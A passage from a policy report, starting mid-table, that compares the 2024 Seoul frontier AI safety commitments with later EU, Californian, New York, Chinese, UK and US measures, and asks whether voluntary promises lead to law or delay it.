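| VI: follow the commitments and assign responsibility | Named roles, resources and a yearly check | Follow the framework and describe internal governance | A system for handling incidents |
| VII: be transparent | Mainly towards the AI Office | Public reports on new models | Report to the ministry |
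| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Explain how they influenced the decision to proceed | Describe the use of outside assessors | No match |

The laws also contain duties that the Seoul text lacks. The companies did not promise in Seoul to report accidents, but all these governments expect them to. The EU Code gives its signatories as little as two days to report when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

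### China's industry commitments

China has its own voluntary text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories included Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, so the text covers several major developers that never signed in Seoul. The companies pledged to assess a model's safety before making it public, to keep testing it throughout its life, including by red-teaming, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. Those promises are close to paragraphs I and III of the Seoul text. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

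The resemblance is weaker on the parts of the Seoul text that were new in 2024. The passages quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* do not include a promise to publish a framework or to stop. The paper, most of whose co-authors work at Chinese universities, recommends that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory, which suggests that the industry's promises do not already have that effect. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

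Unlike American law, Chinese law has since 2023 required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mainly covers content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. If regulators added tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, China would have a stronger way to stop a dangerous model than anything in the Seoul text. Official guidance already lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among AI's risks, but it is not binding.

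### Did Seoul cause any of this?

The EU's duties cannot have come from Seoul. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened, and had settled its contents months before. The Code of Practice is more likely to have drawn on Seoul, because the Act's rules on these models do not mention a safety framework, so the drafters must have taken the idea from another source. A memo by Velasco and colleagues says that the Code built on the summits. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the groups that drafted the Code and were in a position to know. However, the memo came out six months before the final Code and warns that its authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

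The Code's recitals, which explain its principles, do not mention the Seoul commitments. But one measure names the international network of safety institutes as a possible source of information about risks, and that network grew out of the governments' promises in Seoul.

In California, the evidence points more clearly to the companies' own practices as the source of the law. SB 1047 already required a written safety protocol when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit. The opening findings of SB 53 say that major developers had voluntarily established the practice of publishing frameworks, but that not all of them report enough. Three American advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). New York then modeled its law on California's, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible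 AI Safety and Education Act*.

All these texts seem to derive from the policy that Anthropic wrote with METR's help in 2023. Seoul probably contributed indirectly, by making such policies look more like an industry standard by the time legislators copied them. California's legislators would have found it harder to call them industry practice if only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published frameworks.

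The UK government has made the clearest official statement that Seoul would lead to a law, but the UK still has no such law. After the 2024 election, the government said it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, through legislation that would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had yet to act, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

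### Do voluntary promises prepare law or delay it?

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of safety frameworks, argued that companies could use them to try out rules before governments adopted them. The American state laws fit that argument. Legislators did not have to invent a framework, and companies could hardly call frameworks impractical when a dozen of them had published one. The Seoul commitments also did not prevent these laws, since California passed SB 53 only 16 months after the summit.

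The stop clause is harder to explain this way. In August 2024, three months after signing in Seoul, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, and Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Their reasons went beyond its ban on releasing dangerous models and included a preference for federal rules and fear of being sued over what other people did with their models. Not all signatories opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. But OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently did not see their promise to stop as a reason to support a law that could force them to do so.

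So voluntary promises may help commitments that companies find easy become law, but do little for the harder ones. Publishing a framework was easy, and it became compulsory. The commitment that would be hardest to keep, if a company ever had to, remains voluntary in the United States, where most of the companies are.

Critics fear that voluntary promises also give governments an excuse to wait, and some evidence from the United States supports them. Companies meant the 2023 White House commitments to last only until regulation replaced them, but three years later Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. However, Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law, where there was no comparable set of promises, so the commitments may not have made much difference.

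On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it addresses the internal governance that safety frameworks tend to neglect. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it can't be enforced in court.

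The accord could help bring about a law if the auditors publish their findings, because legislators would then have evidence about which companies keep their promises. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Neither step gives an auditor the power to block a model's release.

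The more serious danger is that the accord will be used to argue for overriding existing state laws. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. If Congress did so and left only the accord, American developers would again have no legal duty to follow the frameworks they publish.
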